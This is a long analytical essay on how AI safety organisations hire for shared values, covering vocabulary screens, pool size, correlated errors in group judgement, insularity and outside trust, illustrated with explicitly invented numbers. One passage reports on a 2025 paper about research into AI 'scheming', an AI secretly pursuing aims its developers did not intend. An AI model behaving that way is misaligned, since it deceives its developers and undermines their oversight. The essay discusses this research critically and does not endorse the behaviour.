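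Written applications have also become less informative, because AI has made them so easy to produce that a large number no longer indicates much interest in the job. One organisation received 670 for a single post. Recruiters also described CVs that matched the job description too perfectly to be believable, and one had spoken to candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. One interviewee said that an employer with hundreds of applications may spend as little as 30 seconds on each. In that time, a reviewer can recognise a programme they already know much more easily than a sacrifice of a kind they haven't seen before.

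Some employers in the first study put commitment first, reasoning that a new employee can learn about the field on the job but is unlikely to start caring about it. Others put competence first. They thought that anyone willing to work in AI safety for the salary on offer must already care to some extent, and that stricter screening would drive away good people.

The argument from low pay has some force at a small non-profit but none at an AI company that pays very well. It has also weakened because recent cuts in government, non-profits and large technology firms have left many experienced people looking for work, and a modest salary is attractive to someone who has just lost a well-paid job. Employers who put commitment first expect people who don't care to make bad decisions about the mission, while those who put competence first expect committed amateurs to do the job badly. Neither group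 has tested its prediction, and both could easily be right.

Both approaches need a way to recognise commitment. In the second study's most worrying finding, five people on the hiring side independently described questions that were meant to screen for values but actually tested familiarity with the community. They covered which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A candidate who has worried about AI for years but discussed it only with her husband would do badly on all of them.

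The first study also found this confusion among hiring managers, who tended not to separate commitment from context and could take a newcomer's ignorance for indifference. Meanwhile, candidates who knew the language might only be performing commitment. One candidate in the second study had systematically tried out different descriptions of the same experience, depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about values or competence. This isn't dishonest, and career advisers commonly recommend it. But an employer that can't tell her two versions apart is learning how well she judged what it was looking for.

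How much this matters depends on how quickly people can acquire context. Several participants in the first study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles within weeks. One had seen an organisation hire a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person knew enough to do the job within weeks and went on to do it extremely well. A former field-builder who read the study suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards. He thought new staff would need a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and that people in the field see the world so differently that a short summary of their views gives only an illusion of understanding. If he is right, employers have some reason to prefer candidates who already have context, though this would still not be a preference for commitment.

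Rejected candidates can also misjudge why they were turned down. One applicant complained publicly that the Centre for Effective Altruism had rejected him for not being "tightly value aligned" after an otherwise excellent application. The hiring manager replied that this account of the decision was inaccurate and gave permission to publish the rejection email. The applicant preferred not to argue. Employers seldom explain rejections in detail, so disputes like this one are hard for outsiders to settle.

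Employers hiring for operations roles came closest to agreeing on work tests, which they liked whatever they thought about values. One organisation was surprised to find that people with impressive CVs did poorly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A work test lets an employer avoid the argument about values, which is useful when hiring a bookkeeper but a drawback if the job needs someone who cares.

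### Which jobs need it

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, thinks plenty of operations jobs don't require deep mission alignment, including those in human resources, finance, legal work, marketing and facilities. But he thinks leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. Others in the field make nearly the same division between "hard" operations, such as finance and law, and "soft" operations, such as running programmes or managing talent. They argue that a programme manager has to notice opportunities that someone without commitment and context would miss.

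The division is sensible because an outside auditor can check the accounts, whereas an employer may take years to find out that a programme manager admitted the wrong fellows. A finance director's character still matters, as the fraud at FTX showed, but the employer needs honesty in that role, and a person can be honest about money without any opinion on AI.

The sceptical field-builder pointed out that an employer that hires someone without shared values may have to limit how far that person can be promoted, which would be awkward. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but a capable programme manager will eventually want to run the organisation, so an employer may want to know at the start whether she would be fit to run it. He also noted that once she has entered the field, another employer may give her a job she is badly suited to.

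Employers' demand for commitment, context and competence together may explain why they report a shortage while turning away hundreds of people. Two organisations launching a training programme for generalists reported that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract five or fewer qualified applicants out of hundreds. Suppose 300 people apply, of whom 30 per cent are committed, 20 per cent know the field well and 10 per cent have the professional skill. If these qualities are unrelated, about two people have all three. An employer willing to teach the new hire about the field has about nine to choose from.

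### How many committed people a vocabulary test loses

Imagine that 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them are committed. The employer can't tell which 30, so it uses a values screen that mostly tests vocabulary. The screen passes 60 per cent of the committed candidates and 20 per cent of the others.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not committed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
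| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The screen raises the share of committed candidates from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. But 14 of the 32 who pass aren't committed, so an employer that assumes they all are will be wrong about nearly half of them. The employer will also have turned away 12 committed candidates.

Those 12 probably come disproportionately from outside the AI safety community. Suppose 10 of the 30 committed candidates belong to that community, and all 10 pass because they know the vocabulary. Then only 8 of the 20 outsiders pass, and all 12 lost candidates are outsiders. The screen would look excellent to the organisation's staff, because every committed candidate they already knew passed.

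These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. To measure them, an employer would have to hire some people who failed its screen and see how they turned out. Employers could choose evidence that is harder to imitate than vocabulary, which would change the figures considerably.

### What a smaller pool does to ability

An employer that rejects people for their values also chooses from fewer candidates, and the best of a small group is usually less able than the best of a large one. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is unrelated to who passes the screen. The best of 100 candidates will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average applicant, or better than roughly 99.4 per cent of applicants. If the screen leaves only 20, the best of them will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or better than about 97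 per cent.

The same method gives the cost of the vocabulary test in the example above.

| Who is in the pool | Number | Expected ability of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 100 | 2.5 |
| Everyone who passes the vocabulary test | 32 | 2.1 |
| Everyone who is committed | 30 | 2.0 |
| Committed people who pass the test | 18 | 1.8 |

An employer that insists on commitment gives up about half a standard deviation even if it can recognise commitment perfectly. If it judges commitment by vocabulary, it gives up roughly another 0.2. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from requiring commitment, and that loss may well be worth accepting for a researcher whose work nobody can check.

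The table also assumes that employers can tell who is best. They can't, and the worse they are at it, the less they lose by narrowing the pool. If an employer's assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, the person it picks from 100 candidates will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the person it picks from 20 will be about 0.9 above. The loss from using the smaller pool falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3. A correlation of around 0.5 may be realistic. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. Those figures come from fewer than 70 fellows a round, all of whom had already been selected.

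Passing the screen may also be correlated with ability. If the 20 people who pass are the highest scorers on a test that has a 0.3 correlation with ability, the best of them will be about 2.2 standard deviations above average instead of 1.9, and most of the loss in ability from screening disappears. If the correlation is minus 0.3, the best will be only about 1.4 above average, and the loss becomes very large.

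For junior researchers the correlation could well be positive, because people who care about a problem spend years practising on it. MATS fellows with referees in AI safety were rated slightly higher, which fits this, although the halo effect makes all such ratings suspect. For senior operations staff the correlation is more likely to be negative. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a market that mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The author had been in the field for only four months and relied partly on anecdotes, but the claim is plausible. AI safety was tiny ten years ago, so people with twenty years of management experience got it elsewhere.

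Employers in the first interview study described the results of filling roles from inside. At one organisation, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would, and others had to correct their work and train them. Elsewhere, good researchers had left research to become managers out of duty, and were using courses and AI tools to learn how to manage people.

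### Who is in the pool

A screen that rewards familiarity with EA will tend to select people who resemble its members. Forlini and Nolan report that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 68.8 per cent were male, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left politically, and their average age was 32.4. An employer that recruits through EA conferences and friendships draws its candidates from roughly this group, even if nobody there wants to exclude anyone.

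The survey doesn't describe the staff of AI safety organisations, and technical fields have many men for reasons unrelated to EA. About half of MATS's fellows come from outside the United States, according to *Applying to MATS*, so a narrow recruiting network needn't mean a single nationality. But the figures on age do agree with the interviews. One participant in the first study said that colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than in any other sector where they had worked. For a laboratory that needs a head of operations, this is first a practical problem and then a question of fairness. Politics matters most in policy jobs, where the employers MATS interviewed wanted people who could build relationships across party lines. A group of similar people may also reason less well together.

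Some hiring screens that look for personal sacrifice favor applicants with money. Three of the professionals in the second interview study said they could afford months of unpaid or badly paid work to enter the field, but knew others who couldn't. An employer that takes volunteering as proof of commitment will see more of that proof from people with savings or a well-paid spouse.

Interviewers may also judge people by the sector they come from. A public health worker with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She replied that in her job she had mostly made decisions about new problems without enough information or resources. AI safety research involves much the same kind of work.

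### Leaving the post empty

Employers who screen heavily usually say that a bad hire is worse than a vacancy, and some in the second interview study said explicitly that they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk one. The people MATS interviewed gave a good reason for this caution. Senior researchers can properly supervise only a few people, so a poor hire takes supervision away from a better one.

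MATS once gave two further reasons for selecting people motivated by existential risk. Training someone without that motivation could help them do capabilities work, and it might take a place from someone who has it.

The vocabulary test shows when this defence works. Suppose all candidates are equally able, a committed hire does 10 units of good, an uncommitted hire does 8 units of harm, and an empty post does nothing. A random choice from all 100 applicants then does 2.6 units of harm on average, so the employer should leave the post empty. A random choice from the 32 who pass the test does about 2.1 units of good on average. In that case a crude screen is much better than none, even though it rejects 12 committed people.

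Now suppose that a hire who isn't committed does 8 units of good, as a competent accountant might. Choosing from everyone then yields 8.6 units on average, and choosing only from those who pass the screen yields about 9.1. The screen adds half a unit, which could easily be outweighed by the ability lost in choosing from a smaller pool.

An empty post can also do harm. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that lacking a good head of operations may prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers. If the vacancy does 3 units of harm, hiring at random from all 100 is better than waiting if an uncommitted hire would do less than about 8.6 units of harm. The limit was about 4.3 when the vacancy did no harm. Employers who think dangerous AI could arrive within a few years should find long vacancies especially harmful. Yet one senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months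 for a job managing a small team, and several others said the field takes far bigger risks with its grants than with its staff.

A recruiter who had worked in heavily regulated financial firms said those firms treat bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled jobs. They rely on a consistent hiring process and then on managing performance. That is easier in a firm with enough managers to notice a mistake early. Many AI safety organisations have fewer than 50 staff and are short of managers, so a bad hire might go unnoticed for months, particularly in the research jobs where results are hardest to judge.

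## How hiring for shared values affects a group's judgement

People who passed the same values screen probably share some false beliefs, and a false belief that everyone on the staff holds can go unnoticed even longer than a bad hire. A laboratory could therefore hire only able and committed researchers and still be worse at spotting its own mistakes than a more mixed group.

### Cremer's argument

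Carla Zoe Cremer set out this worry in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, an essay that draws on her experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020. Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible, she wrote, but nobody is sure what is good or how to bring it about. They will therefore make mistakes, which they can correct only if somebody notices and the others listen. A group that agrees strongly on values tends to think alike in other ways too, so fewer of its members will question shared assumptions, and its mistakes will last longer.

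Cremer was most concerned about assumptions that people don't know they are making or have never examined. Small disputes don't expose these, and may even reassure a group that it is good at criticising itself. Exposing them takes strong disagreement about something basic, from someone the others take seriously. She thought EA's admiration for intelligence made this harder. When a leader's decision looks wrong, the leader may have made a mistake or the critic may have misunderstood, so people who are afraid of seeming slow keep quiet.

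She granted that agreement helps a group work quickly, because its members don't spend time arguing about basics such as whether the scientific method works. But she complained that effective altruists had confused efficiency with effectiveness, and were rushing towards a goal they hadn't checked.

Cremer's best figures concern moral theory. In a 2019 survey, 81 per cent of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Among philosophers, the figure was 23 per cent. Cremer allowed that consequentialism might be correct. She acknowledged having much less evidence on whether effective altruists also shared mistakes about facts. But she reported that other members had told her of similar worries and wouldn't voice them publicly, for fear of losing respect or funding. If many members kept quiet for these reasons, feedback within the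 group was already failing.

### The replies

Many commenters on the essay agreed with parts of it. The most interesting objection came from one who saw the part of EA concerned with the long-run future as an interest group for future people, one voice among many. The commenter argued that effective altruists ought to be far more diverse if they were going to settle humanity's whole future, but that an interest group can reasonably put efficiency first. The commenter added that nearly every moral theory favours reducing existential risk.

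A laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities fits this description quite well, but a company that decides the character of a model used around the world doesn't, because its staff make choices for people who have no say in them.

Another commenter described how a need for speed could justify uniformity, though they personally wanted EA to spend more time questioning its basic assumptions. New companies are said to benefit from similar staff because being slow is a bigger danger to them than being wrong. People who fear an imminent catastrophe could likewise accept being wrong about many things if they prevent it in time. But speed helps only if they are right about how to prevent it, which is the hard part of AI safety. Someone else in the discussion suggested that a community should start uniform and allow more variety later, since the reverse is much harder. More than a thousand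 people work in AI safety, so the field is probably ready for more variety.

Feedback from outsiders can also be bad. When Cremer complained that effective altruists seldom publish in peer-reviewed journals, a commenter replied with a story the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had told in an interview. Karnofsky's colleague David Roodman re-examined the research on whether imprisonment reduces crime. Roodman found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies and concluded that the United States could imprison fewer people with no expected effect on crime. Many journals rejected the paper. Karnofsky thought they did so because it contained no new method, even though its conclusion mattered a great deal to policymakers. If he was right, an organisation needs critics who care about the question it is trying to answer, and some of them will have to share its aims.

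### Growing alike without a screen

An employer can stop screening applicants for values and still end up with a uniform staff, even if nobody intends it. Cremer described how people who like a community's blogs, vocabulary and hobbies apply for its jobs, leaders pick applicants who think as they do, and those who feel out of place leave or never apply.

Imagine a laboratory of 100 people, half of them from the EA community. Each year 10 per cent of the EA staff leave, as do 20 per cent of the others, who have fewer friends there. If their replacements match the mix of staff at the start of that year, as they might when people recommend their friends, EA staff will make up 73 per cent of the laboratory after ten years, and their share will keep rising.

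If the laboratory notices this and makes sure that half of its recruits are always outsiders, the insiders' share still climbs towards two-thirds. It levels off there, with about seven people from each group leaving every year. These rates are invented, but an employer worried about uniform thinking needs to know who resigns as well as who applies.

Recruiting through friends is tempting because it is so much less work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told the reporter of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it was "just so much easier" to consider someone he already knew. A stranger was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he had to vet. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field that the article criticises.)

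### The arithmetic of shared error

Averaging people's judgements usually improves them, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. It works badly when everybody is wrong in the same direction.

Suppose *N* researchers each estimate how many years it will take before AI can run a biology laboratory unaided. Each person's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. We can split each error into a part that everybody shares, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by *N* and leaves the shared part untouched. The variance of the group's average is therefore

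σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

The table gives this variance when σ is 1.

| People in the group | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.145 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.505 |

If one person's estimate is typically off by ten years, the average of 20 people's estimates is typically off by 7.2 years when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and by 3.8 years when it is 0.1. Hiring more people barely helps the first group, because the variance of its average can never fall below half the variance of one person's estimate. The average of three people's estimates when ρ is 0.1 is therefore typically more accurate than the average of any number of people's estimates when ρ is 0.5.

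Like-minded insiders might each be more accurate because they know the field. That could make up for the correlation between their errors, but the advantage would have to be large. For 20 insiders with an error correlation of 0.5 to match 20 people with a correlation of 0.1, each insider's typical error would have to be about half the size.

Even a partly mixed group can do better. Replacing five of the 20 insiders with five equally accurate people whose errors are unrelated to anybody else's lowers the variance from 0.525 to about 0.31, provided the group gives the newcomers' estimates equal weight. If it ignores them and uses only the other 15 estimates, the variance is 0.53, slightly worse than before.

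Uniform laboratories can also form a diverse field. One commenter on Cremer's essay compared altruists to Christians, whose many denominations are each fairly uniform while Christians as a whole keep exploring. If four laboratories of five people have a ρ of 0.5 inside each laboratory and 0 between them, the average of all 20 people has a variance of 0.15, almost as good as if the 20 were thoroughly mixed. A laboratory could therefore hire people who think alike and do little damage to the field's judgement, provided that other laboratories think differently and they all listen to one another.

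Hiring for shared values is more harmful when other laboratories favour the same kind of people. AI safety groups have little of the variety that would limit this harm. Transformer describes groups that depend on the same small circle of donors, hire from the same training programmes and work in a few cities.

### How agreement about values becomes agreement about facts

The formula is about errors, and people who want the same thing aren't necessarily wrong about the same facts. All the surgeons in a hospital want their patients to live, but they may still interpret a scan differently. Shared values raise ρ when the people who hold them also have reading, friends or hopes in common.

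Shared reading is the easiest of these to see. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post first drafted in December 2022, warned that some people who join the field believe AI risk is important without fully understanding why, or without having met strong arguments against it. If an introductory course leaves out an objection, everyone who took it may overlook that objection. An employer could give new staff the best sceptical writing, which would lower ρ without changing anybody's values.

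Copying has a similar effect. Suppose 15 of 20 researchers adopt the estimate of one forecaster they admire, and the other five work out their own. Even if the six estimates have unrelated errors, the average of the 20 has a variance of 0.575, because one person's mistake counts 15 times. A commenter on Cremer's essay proposed that people who report an admired person's belief should also give that person's reason, which others can dispute. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with people in the field, asked them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. A laboratory can encourage this by collecting written estimates before a meeting.

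Researchers' hopes and fears can bias how they interpret evidence. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The paper compares this work with 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which scientists who badly wanted to see language were too ready to find it. It warns that researchers who worry about powerful AI may "over-interpret in favour of ‘rogue’ AI behaviours", and notes that a small, closely connected set of people wrote most of the papers on scheming. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better evidence for that reason.

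This is probably the strongest argument against a values screen for the people who interpret results, because their commitment could bias the research. But hiring people without that commitment wouldn't necessarily produce neutral judgement. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms. Someone with no view about AI risk but valuable shares in an AI company is also biased, in the opposite direction. Putting both kinds of people on one team would cancel some of the error, as would asking each to say in advance what result would change their mind.

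On questions of value, a group's shared values can themselves be the source of error. If everyone deciding which harms count as catastrophic overlooks the same people, averaging their opinions won't reveal the omission. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness and AI safety, objects that AI companies design their published safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected. It also connects the field's ideas with the history of eugenics. We can infer little from that history about whether today's researchers misjudge evidence, but the paper's objection about consultation doesn't depend on it.

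How far a screen raises ρ therefore depends on what it tests. People who pass a screen for commitment to reducing serious harm can still disagree about nearly everything else. In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, critics describe a package of views that includes beliefs about how to reason, and errors in those beliefs are likely to spread from one question to the next. The dispute over Epoch's forecasters showed that some jobs exist to produce an independent judgement, and a screen does most harm in those jobs.

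### The same aim by different methods

When employers want a variety of outlooks, the kind of variety matters, though they often talk as if any would do. For example, suppose a team is choosing among eight designs for a safeguard, arranged in a circle so that design 1 comes after design 8.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 20 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 60 | 90 |

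Nobody on the team can see this table. They start at design 1 and can learn about others only by testing them. Ana tests the designs one and two places ahead, and moves to the better one if it improves on what she has. She gets to design 3 and stops, because 4 and 5 are both worse. Ben tests only the design three places ahead. He goes to 4 and then to 7, where he stops with a quality of 60. A second person who searched the way Ben does would stop there too. But if Ana and Ben take turns, Ana gets the team to 3, Ben moves them on to 6, and Ana finds design 8, the best one.

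Two people who search like Ben do worse than Ana and Ben together, even though Ben does better than Ana when each works alone. The mixed pair succeeds because Ana and Ben search differently and agree on what they are looking for. If Ben secretly wanted the cheapest design, and the good designs cost more, he would keep undoing Ana's progress.

The example suggests that when the aim is settled, a laboratory gains more from people who investigate differently than from people who want different things. It doesn't prove that variety beats ability, because someone who tested one, two and three places ahead would reach design 8 alone, and with different numbers in the table Ben might add nothing.

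Some of the best-known criticism of AI safety can be read as a request for more methods. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the field's prevailing technical approach couldn't answer critical questions about advanced AI, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit the dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying AI as part of the larger social systems in which people use it. Ines, the hospital security specialist, would understand this immediately, because she has probably seen a technically excellent safeguard fail when tired nurses shared a password. A team of mathematicians might not think of that, however much they cared.

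More recent interviews support this reading. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts about what hinders research on people in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as discrimination. Participants said that the two communities had similar goals but different methods, and that the obstacle was getting access to knowledge and people. One said that AI safety hadn't yet matured enough to accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluating AI. However, people who agree to be interviewed about working across the two fields are likely to think it's possible, and Lazar and Nelson's title implies a sharper disagreement over who sets the terms.

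Ignoring applicants' values wouldn't solve this problem, because an employer that ranks everyone by a coding test will still hire people who all use the same methods.

Worley, in *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice*, goes further and plays down shared values. He considers people his real allies if they reason as he does, whatever their goals, because he can argue with them. People who only agree with him might turn on him, and he would then have no common method for settling the dispute. One reader replied that two armies bombing each other use the same methods but are hardly allies. Another proposed testing whether someone is an ally by asking whether you would rather give a million dollars to their cause or burn the money. Worley's critics have the better case on hiring, because a skilled researcher who opposes the laboratory's goals will do more damage than a clumsy one. But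 he is right that colleagues need common standards of evidence, since Ana and Ben can work together only because each accepts the other's test results.

### Giving up too soon

A group can also lose a good idea by agreeing too quickly. Suppose the standard way of detecting deception in AI models works in 50 per cent of trials. A new method would work in 60 per cent, but nobody knows that yet. If one team tries the new method five times, there is a 32 per cent chance that it works fewer than three times and so looks worse than the standard one. If the whole field follows that team's lead, everyone will drop the better method.

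If four teams try the method five times each and pool their results before anyone decides, the chance that it works in fewer than half of the 20 trials falls to about 13 per cent. If each team decides from its own results alone, the chance that all four give up is 1 per cent.

Stubbornness is harmful when the new method is worse. If it works only 40 per cent of the time, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of four independent teams will be encouraged by its first five trials and carry on. It therefore helps the field if teams differ for a while and then learn from one another. This requires some protection from each other's early conclusions, and perhaps a few members who are slow to change their minds, but not different moral views. In the discussion under her essay, Cremer said that a community that looks up to a few stars can change its mind quickly because the others follow,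 and she imagined that one without stars would take longer to agree.

Transformer describes what may be a real case of a group agreeing too quickly. Many newcomers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field, complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work. None of this proves that interpretability was a poor choice, and a few enthusiasts with money can make a topic fashionable in any science. But when everyone in a field hears about the same promising idea from the same people, the field will tend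 to try too few others.

### How closed the field is

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the field produces and spreads its ideas through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and that its culture fused moral convictions with claims about facts.

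Ahmed described the members in Episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. Many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Each of these patterns could raise ρ. But Ahmed's study describes a culture and doesn't test whether its members' judgements were wrong, or more alike than those of other scientists. Ahmed is also a critic who regards much of the alarm about AI as hype. Her team began its research in 2022, when EA was a more common way into the field than it seems to be now.

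Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors into categories by the keywords they used. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one category. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 89.7 per cent.

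These are large numbers, but shared values may not explain them. Ethics researchers kept 68.2 per cent of their collaborations among themselves, close to the safety researchers' 73.5 per cent, though EA had much less to do with how the ethics field grew. People usually write papers with others who study the same subject. More hopefully, 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. The analysis leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it misses much of what safety researchers write.

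A closed group can still correct its mistakes if outsiders can check its work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study as evidence that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and may be becoming a monoculture, and it proposes a code of conduct in response. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly, let others verify their claims, and disclose what happened when people tried to break their systems. An employer could adopt these rules without changing whom it hires.

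The code will help only if outsiders examine it and researchers want them to. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which suggests a group that has stopped looking for feedback.

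### Who will object

Shared values can cause errors, but they can also make errors easier to correct. When an employee says that a project is a waste of time, her manager has to judge whether she is right or just wants the budget for her own work. If he knows that she wants the same outcome as he does, he only has to judge whether she is right. People who trust each other's aims can and often do disagree bluntly about methods.

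People who share a group's values may also speak up more readily. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* argues that people who care deeply about the mission are often more willing to challenge harmful behaviour or bad decisions. It was a reply, in a debate among animal advocates, to a post arguing that charities should be cautious about hiring value-aligned people for work that is easy to monitor, since others could do it. The writer, who had more than 20 years' experience in training and organisational change, agreed that charities would need to get better at managing staff who don't share their values, but thought commitment was a real advantage in a candidate, especially for leaders and in work that is hard to monitor.

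The same post describes the opposite effect in what the writer calls "mission as alibi" cultures. People in them treat the good they are doing as a licence to ignore bad management, and expect staff to put up with it for the sake of the cause. That makes honest disagreement very hard. The writer thinks committed staff are a remedy, but bases this on experience rather than data, and committed staff are also the most easily persuaded by appeals to the cause.

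Both effects are plausible, and a rough calculation can help separate them. Suppose an employee objects to a bad decision when the value she places on correcting it, multiplied by her chance of succeeding, outweighs the downside to her of objecting.

| Employee | Value of correcting the decision | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost of objecting | Objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about the mission | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | No |
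| Committed, and depends on the community | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Committed, with a life elsewhere | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The second employee cares as much as the third and is more likely to persuade her colleagues, but she keeps quiet because her friends, her landlord and her next three possible employers all belong to the same community. Cremer heard in private about this fear of losing respect or funding. Ines is most like the third employee. She has already objected once, at the hospital, and could return to that kind of work if a laboratory fired her.

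By this reasoning, mission-neutral hiring gives up a possible source of dissent, while hiring only from inside the community gives employees more to lose by dissenting. The second employee would still speak up if she thought she had a better than even chance of changing the decision. She is more likely to think so if she has seen her director drop a favourite project because a junior colleague found a flaw in it.

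## How ties to effective altruism affect outside trust

A laboratory's warnings achieve little unless outsiders believe them. Legislators and officials usually can't repeat a safety test, so they judge it partly by who ran it. If they know that many safety researchers came through effective altruism, a movement whose members already expected AI to be dangerous, they may treat a warning as the movement's opinion. They may also refuse to employ anyone connected with the movement.

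### How much a warning loses

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. An evaluator tests the model and issues either a warning or an all-clear. How much the result should change her mind depends on how often she thinks this evaluator warns about dangerous models, and how often about safe ones.

| What the senator thinks of the evaluator | Warns about dangerous models | Warns about safe models | Her estimate of the danger after a warning | Her estimate after an all-clear |
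|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Too quick to see danger | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Under pressure to keep quiet | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous. A reliable evaluator would warn about 18 of those and 8 of the safe ones, so a warning would be right 18 times out of 26, or 69 per cent. If the senator thinks the staff see danger everywhere, she expects them to warn about roughly 48 of the safe ones, so a warning raises her estimate of the danger only from 20 to 29 per cent. She might restrict a model that was more likely than not to be dangerous, but she won't restrict this one. If the evaluator is reliable, leaving the model unrestricted is a serious mistake, even though nobody misled her.

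An outsider is even more reassured by an all-clear from a safety group she considers alarmist than by one from a group she considers reliable. A reputation for alarmism therefore weakens only a group's warnings, which are usually what it most needs people to believe.

An evaluator with ties to effective altruism can win back much of the lost trust if others repeat its work. Suppose an evaluator the senator considers reliable tests the same model and also issues a warning. Her estimate rises from 29 to 79 per cent, assuming the two evaluators don't tend to make the same mistakes. But others can repeat a test only if they know how the first group ran it.

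Outsiders who discount the field's findings may have good reasons. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has had friends in these circles for years, credits them with at least as much integrity as he has. But he finds them good at quantifying their uncertainty within a model of the world and bad at doubting the model itself. Evidence that a researcher is honest wouldn't answer that criticism, though evidence that people with other methods had checked her work might.

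### A grant and an appointment

People were questioning EA's influence in Washington before the Trump administration took an interest. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute. According to VentureBeat, which drew on Politico's reporting, they criticised NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and EA. The legislators' complaint was about procedure and would have applied to any think tank, but RAND's ties probably made the lack of a competition look more like favouritism.

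In 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped pioneer training models on human feedback. He had also started a project to test advanced models, and that project became part of METR. The employees reportedly feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

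The evidence for this revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Some readers inferred that the sources were outsiders, while others thought an employee might have asked for the vague description to avoid being identified. The institute appointed Christiano anyway, and the official announcement called its new leaders "the best in their fields". Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the staff's opposition as a rumour.

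The reported complaint also combined several objections. One source said that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process, which would be a fair objection to anyone's appointment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought him "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, might be uneasy about a new institute that would have to evaluate hypothetical risks. Christiano could have answered that concern by showing them good methods, but he could have done very little about an objection to his ties to effective altruism.

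### Four days in April

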